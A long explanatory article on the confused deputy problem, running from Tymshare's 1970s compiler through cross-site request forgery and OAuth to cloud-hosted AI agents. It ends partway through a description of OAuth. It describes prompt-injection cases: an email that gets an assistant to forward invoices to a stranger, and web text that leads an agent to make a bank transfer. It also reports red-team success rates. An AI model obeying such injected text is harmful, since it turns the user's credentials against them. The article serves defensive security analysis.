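# The confused deputy problem in cloud-hosted AI agents that act with user credentials

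## What a hosted agent is and whose credentials it holds

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and mistakenly uses it for someone who should not have it. The standard example is a 1970s compiler. The problem has returned with AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these agents are hosted, meaning they run on the servers of the company that sells them. That company holds the credentials the agent uses to read a customer's mail, open files or prepare a payment. The agents also read text written by strangers, and a stranger who gets the right text in front of an agent may be able to direct how it uses the customer's access without holding the credentials.

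Access of this kind became an ordinary consumer feature in 2026. By June, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, ChatGPT could send mail from a connected Gmail or Outlook account. In August, Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* described the same ability as a recent addition to Anthropic's assistant Claude, which can also share, move and trash files in Google Drive. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* adds that a new Gmail message can start a task while the user is away, and that certain plugins let US customers trade assets in the chat, with a separate confirmation for each trade. The number of tools available to agents has also grown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February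 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

### How one request travels

Suppose Ana handles invoices for a small firm and uses a hosted assistant that is allowed to read and send her mail. She asks it which customers have not yet paid.

Ana's browser sends her question to the vendor's server, where it reaches the harness, a conventional program that calls the model and carries out the tool calls it requests. The harness adds the vendor's instructions and a list of available tools to the question and passes all of this text to the model. The model has no connection to Gmail and can only produce text. If the next step requires mail, it writes a structured request that names a search tool and the terms to search for. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again.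 *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows that this loop may repeat many times before Ana gets an answer.

The search needs a credential, and vendors can choose where to keep it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps it in a separate vault. The harness sends its request to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault, calls the outside service and returns the result, so the harness never handles the credential. If Ana then wants the unpaid sums totalled by customer, the model can write a short program, which the harness runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's code. A log outside both the harness and the sandbox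 records each step, so that a new harness can resume the work after a crash.

Ana controls her browser and her account settings, and Google runs Gmail. The vendor runs the model, harness, sandbox, log, proxy and vault in between. Real arrangements can be more complicated. A firm may build its assistant on a model it rents from another company, and some of Anthropic's business customers wanted Claude to work on resources inside their own private cloud. But even in the simple case, as Surapani and colleagues observe, the component that chooses an action, the person who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be different. Gmail has to accept or reject a request that Ana did not type and that came from a computer she does not own.

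### Identity, permission and the bearer token

That decision involves two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Google's *Learn about authentication and authorization* compares them to checking in at a hotel. The clerk looks at a guest's identity card to authenticate the guest, then hands over a key that authorizes the guest to enter a room and perhaps the gym. An agent can be authenticated and still not be authorized to take a particular action.

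The principal of an action is the person or organisation on whose authority it should be carried out. When the assistant searches Ana's mailbox for unpaid invoices, the principal is Ana, even though the request comes from the vendor's machines. When Ana connected her account, the vendor's application asked Google for certain kinds of access, Google showed her a consent screen, and once she agreed, Google's authorization server issued the vendor an access token. This procedure follows OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on their behalf at another without sharing a password. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorizing agents.

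Each kind of access that Ana approved is a scope. Two of the Gmail scopes that Google publishes would cover her assistant. One is for viewing messages and settings, and the other is described as "Send email on your behalf."

Tokens of this sort are usually bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that anyone holding it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The sample token in the standard expires after 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token, a second credential that the application can use to obtain further access. An assistant that starts work when a message arrives at three in the morning needs this kind of lasting access, so the vendor has to store a credential that lets the assistant act as Ana while she is asleep.

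On each call, Google's server checks only that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the requested operation. If Ana had approved only reading, an attempt to send would fail with an insufficient-scope error. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending mail does not specify the recipient, the task or any limit on the content. Ana's permission therefore covers every message the assistant sends, whatever prompted it. Security engineers call this ambient authority, in contrast to a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use.

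Vendors also add their own approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, although on Team and Enterprise plans the account's owners decide whether members can turn the prompt off. ChatGPT has similar settings, the most permissive of which allows all actions for eligible apps. OpenAI says these settings change when ChatGPT asks before using its access, but not the access itself. The vendor's software enforces the prompt, so Ana's Google token grants the same access whether the prompt is on or off.

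### Text that the model treats as an instruction

A stranger then emails Ana, asking whatever software is processing the mailbox to send her invoices to an outside address. The assistant retrieves the email along with the rest of her mail.

This is a case of prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. David C explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, so engineers know how to stop SQL injection, where a visitor types a database command into a web form. A language model predicts what comes next in a single run of text. Here that text includes both Ana's question and the stranger's request, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. In the article's example,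 a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, though not everyone in the field accepts that description.

If the model does treat the stranger's request as an instruction, it produces a call to forward the invoices. The harness passes the call on, the proxy attaches Ana's credential, and Google's server sends the invoices because the token is valid and its scope covers sending. Each component did the check it was built to do, so none malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar path, in which a user authorizes an agent only to summarize invoices from an inbox and a message there leads to an unauthorized transfer or payment. They note that the service at the end of the chain can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's text caused the call.

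An approval prompt could still catch it if Ana has left the prompt on and reads it, but people who must confirm too many actions start to confirm them mechanically. Ana might also limit what triggers the assistant. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says that a task triggered by new mail can have conditions on the sender or subject. This helps if she wants the assistant to react only to known customers, but much less if it has to sort mail from people she has never met.

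Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These gains make the invoice attack unlikely to work on a given day against a current model, but they do not amount to a permission check. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to hijack it, still advised against production systems in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through. Anyone who has Ana's address can email her any number of times, and she cannot recall an invoice after it is sent.

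### Four failures that need separate remedies

At least four different things can go wrong with an agent's credentials, and only two of them involve a confused deputy. People use the term loosely for almost any such failure.

**An agent can use its own wider authority for a user who lacks it.** Suppose Ana's firm also runs a staff assistant under an administrator's account. Ana asks it for everyone's salaries, and it gives them to her because it can read the personnel database, although she has no right to see it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a 2026 paper, uses the same example and defines the failure formally. Let R be the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs. The failure occurs when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent grants the access anyway. To prevent this, the agent should act with the permissions of the user who is asking.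 Ana's mail assistant already does, because its token covers only her account. Anthropic says its Google connectors mirror the user's existing permissions. The risk is greater where an administrator has given one application access to the data of every user in an organisation, which Google allows through domain-wide delegation.

**In the invoice example, the agent uses Ana's authority for a stranger.** The formal condition above does not detect this, because Ana is entitled to her own mailbox and the pair (Ana, mailbox) is in R. Restricting the agent to Ana's permissions does not help, since those are the permissions the stranger wants to use. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for this case, in which injected content manipulates an agent into exercising legitimate authority toward an attacker's goal. It summarizes the problem as "The agent is authorized;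 the use is not intended." Two papers from the same year therefore use the same term for different failures, and the remedy for the first does not fix the second. The term fits both because a program with legitimate authority serves somebody who should not have it, an over-curious employee in the first case and an outsider in the second.

**Someone copies the token and uses it elsewhere.** *Delegation Without Trust* lists token theft as a separate threat. A thief with Ana's bearer token can call Gmail directly, bypassing the vendor's harness and any check or approval prompt that could stop an attacker working through her assistant. The theft may still begin with prompt injection. Anthropic describes an earlier design of its own in which the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its environment.

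**The vendor's own staff or machines abuse the credential.** An employee with access to the vault, or a faulty internal system, could read Ana's mail with a token that Google properly issued to the vendor, without anyone deceiving the assistant or stealing anything from outside. Routine maintenance can also expose user data. When agents got stuck in Anthropic's earlier design, an engineer could find the cause only by opening a command line inside the container, which often held user data as well. Anthropic writes that this "essentially meant we lacked the ability to debug", so the company evidently treated such access as off limits, though only by choice, since the machines were its own. Google provides some outside oversight by requiring a security assessment of any application that stores or transmits data from the most sensitive Gmail scopes through servers. Those scopes include permission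 to read Ana's mail, while permission only to send mail on her behalf is in a less sensitive class.

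## The 1970s compiler that overwrote a billing file

In the 1970s, Tymshare sold time on its computers. Customers connected over telephone lines, often from a teletype, and ran programs on shared machines. By 1975 the company handled about 450,000 interactive sessions a month, according to the Computer History Museum's *There is no cloud*. One of the programs on offer destroyed Tymshare's billing records. Norm Hardy described the loss about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave the problem its name. Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

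The compiler, which translated programmers' code into a form the machine could run, was stored in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare had added code to the compiler that collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a permission called the home files license, with which the operating system let a program write to files in its home directory. Frantz (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, places the feature on Tymshare's SDS 940 computers.

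SYSX also held the billing file, (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then called the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had the home files license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The permission check worked as its designers intended. It tested whether the compiler could write to the file, which it could, but nothing tested whether the customer had that permission. Frantz explains that designers of early timesharing systems expected users to run their own code and therefore trust it.

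### Why the obvious repairs failed

Hardy considers several ways the compiler could filter output file names and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but the output code predated that directory name, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever Tymshare added another.

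Hardy also points out that the output code was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the home files license for an unrelated purpose. To notice the danger, someone would have had to examine every case in which the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's rules also kept growing. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission risked opening a hole in a program that had been secure, while restrictions broke programs that had a legitimate need for access.

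Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler serving "two masters". It ran with the permissions of the customer who started it, plus Tymshare's permission through the license. It was meant to use Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. But the compiler had no way to specify which permission it was using when it asked to open a file, so the operating system accepted whichever one sufficed.

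Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could ask to open the debugging file on the customer's authority alone, and a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. This fixed the compiler's problem, but some applications needed more than two authorities. The new call also did not cover other resources that had their own permission mechanisms, and the changes spread through the system. The fix worked only if every programmer remembered to select the right authority before each request.

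Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem either. An access control list is attached to a resource and records who may use it and how. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper by Tyler Close, argues that such lists cannot support correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because messages between programs do not retain the necessary information. At Tymshare, the compiler's request to the operating system did not record that the customer had chosen the file. Close finds the same error behind attacks on web applications, including ones that exploit browser cookies.

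### Joining the name to the permission

Both the license and an ordinary access list provide ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. With Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file by name and presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

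A capability, by contrast, both names a resource and permits its use. Anyone can type a file name, but doing so does not produce a capability. In another 2015 message, titled *Capability Myths Demolished* after the paper, Frantz gives the rules for the version of capabilities that most working systems used. A program can start with a capability, receive one from another program, or get one by creating the object it refers to. It can then use the capability or pass it on through another capability.

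Under these rules the compiler's work would go as follows:

1. Tymshare installs the compiler with a capability to write to (SYSX)STAT. The compiler has no general permission over SYSX.
2. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to write to one of the customer's own files.
3. The compiler writes the statistics through the first capability and the debugging output through the second. It looks up no file names.

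To overwrite the billing file, a customer must now pass the compiler a capability for it. The customer doesn't have one, and knowing the file's name doesn't provide one. The attempt fails on the customer's side, before the compiler does anything, so the compiler's author doesn't have to anticipate it.

Hardy reports that engineers feared capabilities would fill most of a system's storage, but Hardy's capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable ones built on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. The savings depended on building the whole system around capabilities. Hardy writes that some systems that added them to traditional permissions got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

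Miller and colleagues dispute the belief, held by many computer scientists, that the two approaches are equivalent. The usual argument for equivalence starts from a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, where each cell records the permitted access. An access list stores one column and a capability list stores one row, so both seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table omits how a program refers to a resource. With access lists, the name and the permission come from different places. At Tymshare, the operating system combined a name from the customer with permission from the license.

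Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties. The first, the absence of ambient authority, means that a program has to select the permission it uses. In their simplified version of the story, the compiler holds one key to the billing file for its own records and accepts another key from the customer for debugging output. This is safe as long as the compiler uses each key for its intended purpose, but a badly written compiler could still bring back the old problem by trying every key it holds until one opens the file. The second property is that nobody can designate a resource without also supplying the authority to use it. They argue that this rule prevents an attacker from getting a deputy to act on a resource that the attacker has no right to name.

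In the exchange with Frantz, Jerry Leichter objected that the paper was a polemic. He said it answered each criticism of capabilities with a cleverer version of them but never allowed access lists the same improvements. His example was the VMS operating system, which could attach an access list to a running program. Frantz replied that the paper had used no extensions, since systems with the full capability model existed in the 1970s. The VMS example is also weak for this problem. The home files license was already a permission attached to a running program, and more such permissions would give a deputy more authority without recording whose request it was serving.

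### Attacks that capabilities let through

Miller and colleagues' claim covers attackers who choose the resource. Other writers took it to mean that capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk disproved that broader claim in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016).

They built a very small programming language in which every memory location r has an owner O(r) and principals are ordered by trust. Code that runs for principal P may write to r only if P ≥ O(r), meaning that P ranks at least as high as the owner. They gave the language two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks this condition when the code tries to write. Under capabilities, it checks earlier and prevents code from obtaining a reference that it may not use. Access control allows strictly more programs to run. For example, it lets a program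 store a reference to a location that the program has no right to change, whereas the capability rules stop that program at once.

Both sets of rules guarantee that no code writes where it lacks permission. That guarantee would not have helped Tymshare, whose compiler had permission to write to the billing file. Rajani and colleagues therefore needed a separate definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks. Take any code that an attacker might run, and any location that the attacker wants to change. At least one of two conditions must hold when the program ends:

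- The location would have the same final value whatever code the attacker had run.
- The attacker could have written that final value directly, using only the attacker's own permissions.

A confused deputy attack requires an attacker who can influence what the deputy does but lacks the authority to do it directly. The Tymshare attack met both requirements, because the customer's source code affected what ended up in the billing file and the customer could not have written there directly. Capabilities prevent this attack because the customer can never obtain a reference to the billing file to pass to the compiler.

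Now suppose the deputy already holds the reference. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program copies a value from a location the attacker can change into one the attacker cannot. If the attacker puts 42 in the first location, the program writes 42 to the second. The attacker has not named the protected location or received any capability to it, so the attack breaks no capability rule. The paper compares this to an attacker reaching a protected database through a web server. In another example, the attacker changes only a true-or-false setting, which determines whether the trusted program writes 41 or 42.

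The paper's defense against these attacks tracks where values come from. Each value carries a label for the least trusted source that contributed to it, and before writing the value to a location, the system compares that label with the location's owner. A simpler version tracks only values that the program reads and copies. The full version also tracks influence through branches, so it detects when an untrusted setting determined which instruction ran. The table shows what each method stops in the paper's examples.

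| What the attacker controls | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The value that the deputy copies | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A setting that selects what the deputy writes | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |

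Capabilities alone are enough only if neither the trusted code nor the memory it starts with contains a protected reference that the attacker wants to change. Such restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes", by the paper's own account. Full tracking avoids these restrictions, but it adds work at run time and blocks some harmless programs.

It also needs exceptions, because a customer who submits a longer program may properly receive a larger bill and so must have some influence on the billing file. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark a passage of code as endorsed, which exempts it from the definition and from the provenance check. The proof that full tracking prevents every attack therefore covers only the unmarked code, and does not rule out an attack that exploits a faulty billing calculation in an endorsed passage.

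Not everyone would count the copied value as a confused deputy attack. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a 2026 thread that Miller started, Alan Karp wrote, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." By that definition, a program that picks the location itself is not confused, even if an attacker picked the contents, and the result of Rajani and colleagues is compatible with what Miller and colleagues wrote. But the wider definition is more useful to someone protecting records, who loses them whether the attacker chose the file or only its new contents.

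*Type-Confusion Security* (2026) discusses confused deputy attacks on exchanges that run as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that handle digital assets. It reports that similar attacks have caused losses of millions of dollars. In its example, the attacker gives the exchange a reference to one of the exchange's own trusted functions in place of an untrusted one. The paper calls capabilities the classic solution but argues that checking the flow of information is less prone to error.

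### A deputy that reads natural language

Ana's mail assistant can send mail to any recipient, much as the home files license let the compiler write to any file in SYSX. Filtering also fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, a problem Hardy would recognise. David C therefore warns against blocking known malicious phrases.

Capabilities still help where the stranger tries to choose the resource. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of a cooking assistant that, while ordering ingredients, finds an instruction on a recipe page to use a particular payment card. Paying by card serves the user's task, so the payment would pass a check on whether the action fits the task. If the user had given the assistant access to only one card for this order, the instruction could not have made it charge another.

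However, a model produces text, so another component must turn the names it writes into capabilities. Karp (2026), in *String processing errors*, considers a file request that starts in a permitted folder and then leaves it, and proposes that the owner keep a list matching each permitted name to a capability, so that any name not on the list resolves to nothing. In the same discussion, Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, cautions that what a name refers to can change while a system is looking it up, even in capability systems.

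Tymshare's repair works less well for AI agents. Its system call worked because a programmer wrote fixed code that selected the customer's authority for debugging output, and no file name could alter that code. If a model has to specify whose authority it is using, it does so based on the same text that contains the stranger's request, which can influence the choice. A deputy that holds several keys and has to match each one to its purpose has the same weakness.

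Tracking influence is harder too. In the small language of Rajani and colleagues, the system can follow a value through each copy and branch. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* notes that with a language model, we have to infer which input led to an action from the workings of a neural network. A cautious system could assume that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. David C cites a rule with much the same effect, that a model drops to the privileges of any party whose information it processes. Under that rule, after opening a stranger's email, Ana's assistant could do only what the stranger could do. This would protect her invoices, but the assistant could no longer answer a new customer from her account.

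To answer that customer, the assistant needs an exception like the one for the compiler's bill. The compiler's author could mark one calculation in advance, because the program always computed the bill in the same place. For an assistant, which influence is acceptable depends on the request. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants the recipe to set the oven temperature, even though a stranger wrote it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* accepts outside instructions if the resulting action serves the user's objective, and suggests that formal rules or a second language model could judge whether it does. The second model would judge from the task's history, which includes the stranger's text.

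## Cross-site request forgery: the browser as confused deputy

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is a confused deputy attack that web developers ran into around 2000. One website gets a visitor's browser to send a request to a second site, which treats the request as the visitor's own. Developers brought the attack under control mostly by checking where requests came from, without rebuilding the web on capabilities or tracking the influence of every value.

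### How a page of recipes can move money

When Ana logs in to her bank, the bank's server gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of text containing a random session identifier, and records that this identifier belongs to her. The browser sends the cookie with every later request to the bank, so Ana doesn't have to type her password on every page.

Any web page can make the browser send requests to other sites, for example by including an image stored elsewhere or a form that submits to another address. The browser chooses which cookies to attach based on the request's destination, and browsers originally attached them regardless of which page had caused the request.

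Suppose Ana stays logged in to her bank and opens a recipe page in another tab. The page contains an invisible form addressed to the bank, with an amount and a stranger's account number already filled in.

1. A short script on the recipe page submits the form as soon as the page loads.
2. The browser sees that the request is going to the bank and attaches the bank's cookie.
3. The bank looks up the session identifier, finds that it belongs to Ana, and confirms that she may move money out of her account.
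4. The bank makes the transfer.

The recipe page cannot read the cookie or the bank's reply, because the browser's same-origin policy stops one site's pages from reading another site's data. Zeller and Felten (2008) point out in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* that the policy still lets a page send requests to another site, which is enough for this attack.

Zeller and Felten found a cross-site request forgery flaw at ING Direct, a US savings bank with over 4.1 million customers. A hostile page could open a checking account in a customer's name, add the attacker as a payee and send the money. The bank's confirmation pages did not prevent this, because the hostile page could also trigger the confirmation request. Encryption did not help either, because the browser encrypted the forged requests like any others. The bank fixed the flaw after Zeller and Felten reported it.

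In this attack, the browser is the deputy, and it misuses the authority of Ana's session at the bank. The recipe page chooses the destination and the details of the transfer, while the browser supplies the cookie. The bank receives both in one request, with nothing to show that they came from different parties. Tymshare's operating system combined a customer's file name with the compiler's license in the same way. *Cookies* (Bingler et al., 2026), the editors' draft of the current cookie standard, also calls cookies a form of ambient authority and warns that a browser may supply the authorization for a resource that an attacker designated.

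### A flaw with several names

Developers of Zope, a system for building websites, described the attack in May 2000 as a "client side trojan". Huseby (2004), in a reply on a security mailing list, credited Jim Fulton of the Zope community with the earliest description Huseby knew of. Zope's *ClientSideTrojan* gives the example of an administrator who logs in to a server's control page and later opens an emailed link to a page that makes the browser delete the server. It explains that the web could check authentication and authorization but had no "way of verifying intent".

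In *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, Sitaker (2000) called it a confused deputy problem that same month and suggested capabilities as the lasting solution. If the web address for an action contained a secret, anyone who knew the address could perform the action directly and would gain nothing by tricking Ana's browser. But Sitaker saw no safe way to do this on the existing web, because addresses leaked into server and proxy logs and to any site a page linked to. LWN, a Linux news site, likewise reported that the flaw was "buried pretty deeply in the structure of the web".

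The name "cross-site request forgery" comes from Peter W's 2001 post, *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*. Peter W observed that vulnerable applications checked whether a request carried authentication information and had all the required arguments before acting on it. Peter W proposed also checking whether the user had really used the application's own form. The application under attack had to make this check, because no message board or mail program could recognise every link that might lead to a harmful request.

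Few sites adopted the idea quickly. Zeller and Felten searched a large library of computing papers and found four on CSRF and 72 on cross-site scripting, a better-known attack in which hostile code runs inside a trusted site. They surveyed about ten popular websites and found serious CSRF flaws in four. On YouTube, the flaws affected nearly every action a user could take. In September 2007, Zeller and Felten told the New York Times about a flaw that revealed readers' email addresses, and the newspaper fixed it about a year later.

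*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) compared the defences then in use and found problems with each. It also described a variant called login CSRF, in which a hostile page logs the visitor in to an honest site under the attacker's account. Ana might then add her credit card to the attacker's PayPal account, believing the account is hers. Many sites protected their other forms but not their login forms.

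### Secret tokens in forms

The most common defence in 2008 was a secret token. The bank puts an unpredictable value in the transfer form it sends to Ana and rejects any transfer that arrives without it. The recipe page can submit a form to the bank, but it cannot read the bank's page, so it cannot include the value. The cookie shows only that a request came from Ana's browser, while the token is evidence that whoever composed the request had access to a form the bank sent to that browser. OAuth's state parameter uses the same idea when a user connects accounts.

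The bank also has to tie the token to Ana's session, or an attacker could use a valid token from their own account. Barth and colleagues recommend computing the token from the session identifier with a secret key, which lets the server check it without storing it. Zeller and Felten instead put the same random value in a cookie and in the form, and have the server compare the two. Their method needs no stored state either, but they acknowledge that an attacker who controls Ana's network connection, for instance through a rogue wireless router, could replace the cookie with a value the attacker knows.

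Tokens fail if they leak. Barth and colleagues examined NoForge, a tool that automatically added tokens to existing websites. NoForge attached them to every link, including links to other sites, so following an outside link gave that site the user's token, which it could use to forge requests.

### The Origin header

A server can also rely on the browser to report which page caused a request. Browsers already did this in the Referer header, which gives the page's full address. But that address can reveal a person's search terms or the contents of a company's internal network, and many networks removed the header. A site that refused requests without the header would turn away legitimate users, but a site that accepted them got no protection, because an attacker could make the browser leave the header out. Facebook's login form had this weakness.

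Barth and colleagues measured how often the header was missing or wrong by spending $200 on advertisements that sent test requests to their own servers. The advertisements received 283,945 impressions over four days in April 2008. The header was missing or wrong for roughly 3–11% of users over unencrypted connections and 0.05–0.22% over encrypted ones. Network equipment can strip a header from unencrypted traffic but usually cannot alter encrypted traffic, so the researchers concluded that networks, not browsers, were removing it. A bank that used only encrypted connections could therefore already require the header.

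For other sites they proposed a new header, Origin, which names the site that caused the request but not the particular page. The browser would send it only with POST requests, which are meant for changing data, and would set it to "null" if it could not determine the origin. A forged transfer would reach the bank with the recipe site's address in the header, and the bank would refuse it. The recipe page could not change the header, because the browser writes it. The check took three lines of firewall rules and also covered login forms, since it did not depend on an existing session. But sites had to stop changing data in response to GET requests, which are meant for fetching pages.

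The Origin header identifies the site that caused the request, which the cookie does not do. Tymshare's operating system had no equivalent record of who had chosen the file name.

### SameSite cookies and Chrome's new default

Tokens and Origin checks protect a site only if its developers add them. With SameSite, a label that a site can put on its cookies, the browser can help by withholding those cookies from some requests that begin on other sites. If the value is Strict, the browser sends the cookie only with requests that begin on the same site. Lax also allows it when someone follows an ordinary link from another site, and None allows it everywhere. Under Strict or Lax, the forged transfer reaches the bank without Ana's cookie, so the bank treats it as coming from someone who has not logged in. The request contains no new field, but the cookie's presence now also indicates where the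 request began.

Strict cookies can confuse people, because someone who clicks a link in webmail to a project page on another site will appear to be logged out there. Bingler et al. suggest using two cookies, a Lax cookie that permits reading and a Strict one that permits changes.

At first the SameSite label protected only sites that used it. Starting in February 2020, Chrome 80 would treat cookies without a label as Lax, according to Chromium Blog's *SameSite Cookie Changes in February 2020* (2020). Google paused the change early in the COVID-19 pandemic to avoid disrupting essential websites and planned to resume on 14 July, according to a later Chromium Blog post (2020). On 11 August the Chromium project raised the rollout target to all users of stable versions from Chrome 80 onward. Unlike Tymshare's repair, Chrome's default protected sites without any work by their developers.

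The IESG, which approves internet standards, accepted the revised cookie specification in December 2025 (*Protocol Action*, 2025). The specification still advises developers to use form tokens as well. Lax cookies accompany some requests from other sites, so a site that changes data in response to an ordinary link remains exposed. The Bingler et al. draft also lets browsers make a temporary exception for unlabelled cookies no more than about two minutes old, because some login procedures finish with a POST request from another site.

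### Why knowing the origin was enough

All three defences keep the cookie as evidence of who is logged in, and add evidence of where the request began. None of them shows whether the user intended the request, which is what the Zope developers wanted to know. A bank could check Ana's intent by requiring her password for every request, but Zeller and Felten judged that this would cause major usability problems. Browsers of the time warned users before submitting a form, but according to the Zope page, many of its readers had probably turned the warning off.

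A request's origin is a good substitute for the user's intent on most websites. If a transfer request comes from the bank's own page, the bank wrote the form and Ana probably filled it in. The browser can report the origin reliably because it keeps pages from different sites apart and tracks which page caused each request.

Checking a request's origin fails when hostile material gets inside the trusted site. Peter W described a webmail service that accepts a command to delete messages only from its own pages. An attacker emails Ana a message containing such a command, disguised as the address of a picture. When she opens the message in webmail, her browser tries to load the picture and sends the command from a webmail page. The command passes the origin check, although Ana did not intend to delete anything. For such sites, Peter W proposed adding to each form a one-time code that the attacker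 cannot guess. Even that fails if the attacker can run a script inside the site, since the script can read the code. Barth and colleagues did not design their defences to stop such scripts, so sites have to block them separately.

### Why the checks do not carry over to agents

An AI agent that follows a stranger's instruction is in much the same position as the webmail page. When Ana's assistant reads the stranger's email and forwards her invoices, the vendor's proxy sends the same request it would send if Ana had asked for it. If Google checked the origin, it would correctly find that the request came from the application Ana had connected.

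Judging by how the other defences work, they would not help either. Suppose an agent operates a browser in which Ana has logged in to her bank, and text on a recipe page leads it to make a transfer. The agent can open the bank's transfer page, fill in the form and press the button, as Ana would. The form contains a valid secret token because the bank sent it to this browser. The Origin header identifies the bank's site, and the browser sends even a Strict cookie because the request begins on the bank's own page. In the original attack, the recipe page had to cause a request to another site, which the defences detect. Here the recipe page only supplies text to the model, and the agent then sends an ordinary request from the bank's page to the bank.

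An extra header would not easily fix this. A browser keeps pages apart, but a model reads them all as one run of text, so the harness cannot observe which page led to the transfer. The harness could send the bank a list of everything the model read before the transfer, but the list would not always show whether the user wanted the transfer. If Ana asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice, the invoice has to influence the payment because it contains the amount and the account number. The list would include the invoice whether the agent paid what Ana owed or obeyed a hidden line in the invoice telling it to pay someone else.

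## OAuth, cloud roles and the intermediary that serves many customers

Before OAuth, people who wanted one online service to use another on their behalf often gave it their password. A late draft of OAuth 2.0 from the IETF, the internet standards body, describes several problems with this practice. If Ana had given an invoice-sorting service her mail password, the service could have deleted her mail as well as read it, and Gmail could not have told the service's requests from hers. To cut off the service, she would have had to change her password, which would also have cut off every other service that used it.

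OAuth, defined in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), gives each application its own credential, so a user can withdraw one application's access without affecting the others. But a single application may hold approvals from thousands of customers, and it has to use the right one for each request. Amazon's cloud and MCP both have a well-documented flaw in which an intermediary uses the wrong approval.

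### The authorization code flow

Suppose Ana wants her assistant to read her firm's accounts. The accounting company runs an MCP server, which makes the accounts available to agents, and an authorization server, which issues tokens. In OAuth's terms, the assistant's vendor is the client. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), Ana connects the two as follows:

1. The vendor's server generates a random secret called the code verifier, and usually a second random value called the state, and stores both. It sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with the state, a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the verifier, the scopes it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
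2. Ana logs in to the accounting company and approves the request on that company's own page. The vendor does not see her password.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the vendor with the state and a temporary authorization code.
4. The vendor checks the state, then sends the code and the original verifier directly to the authorization server.
5. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash from step 1. If they match, it issues an access token and often a refresh token.

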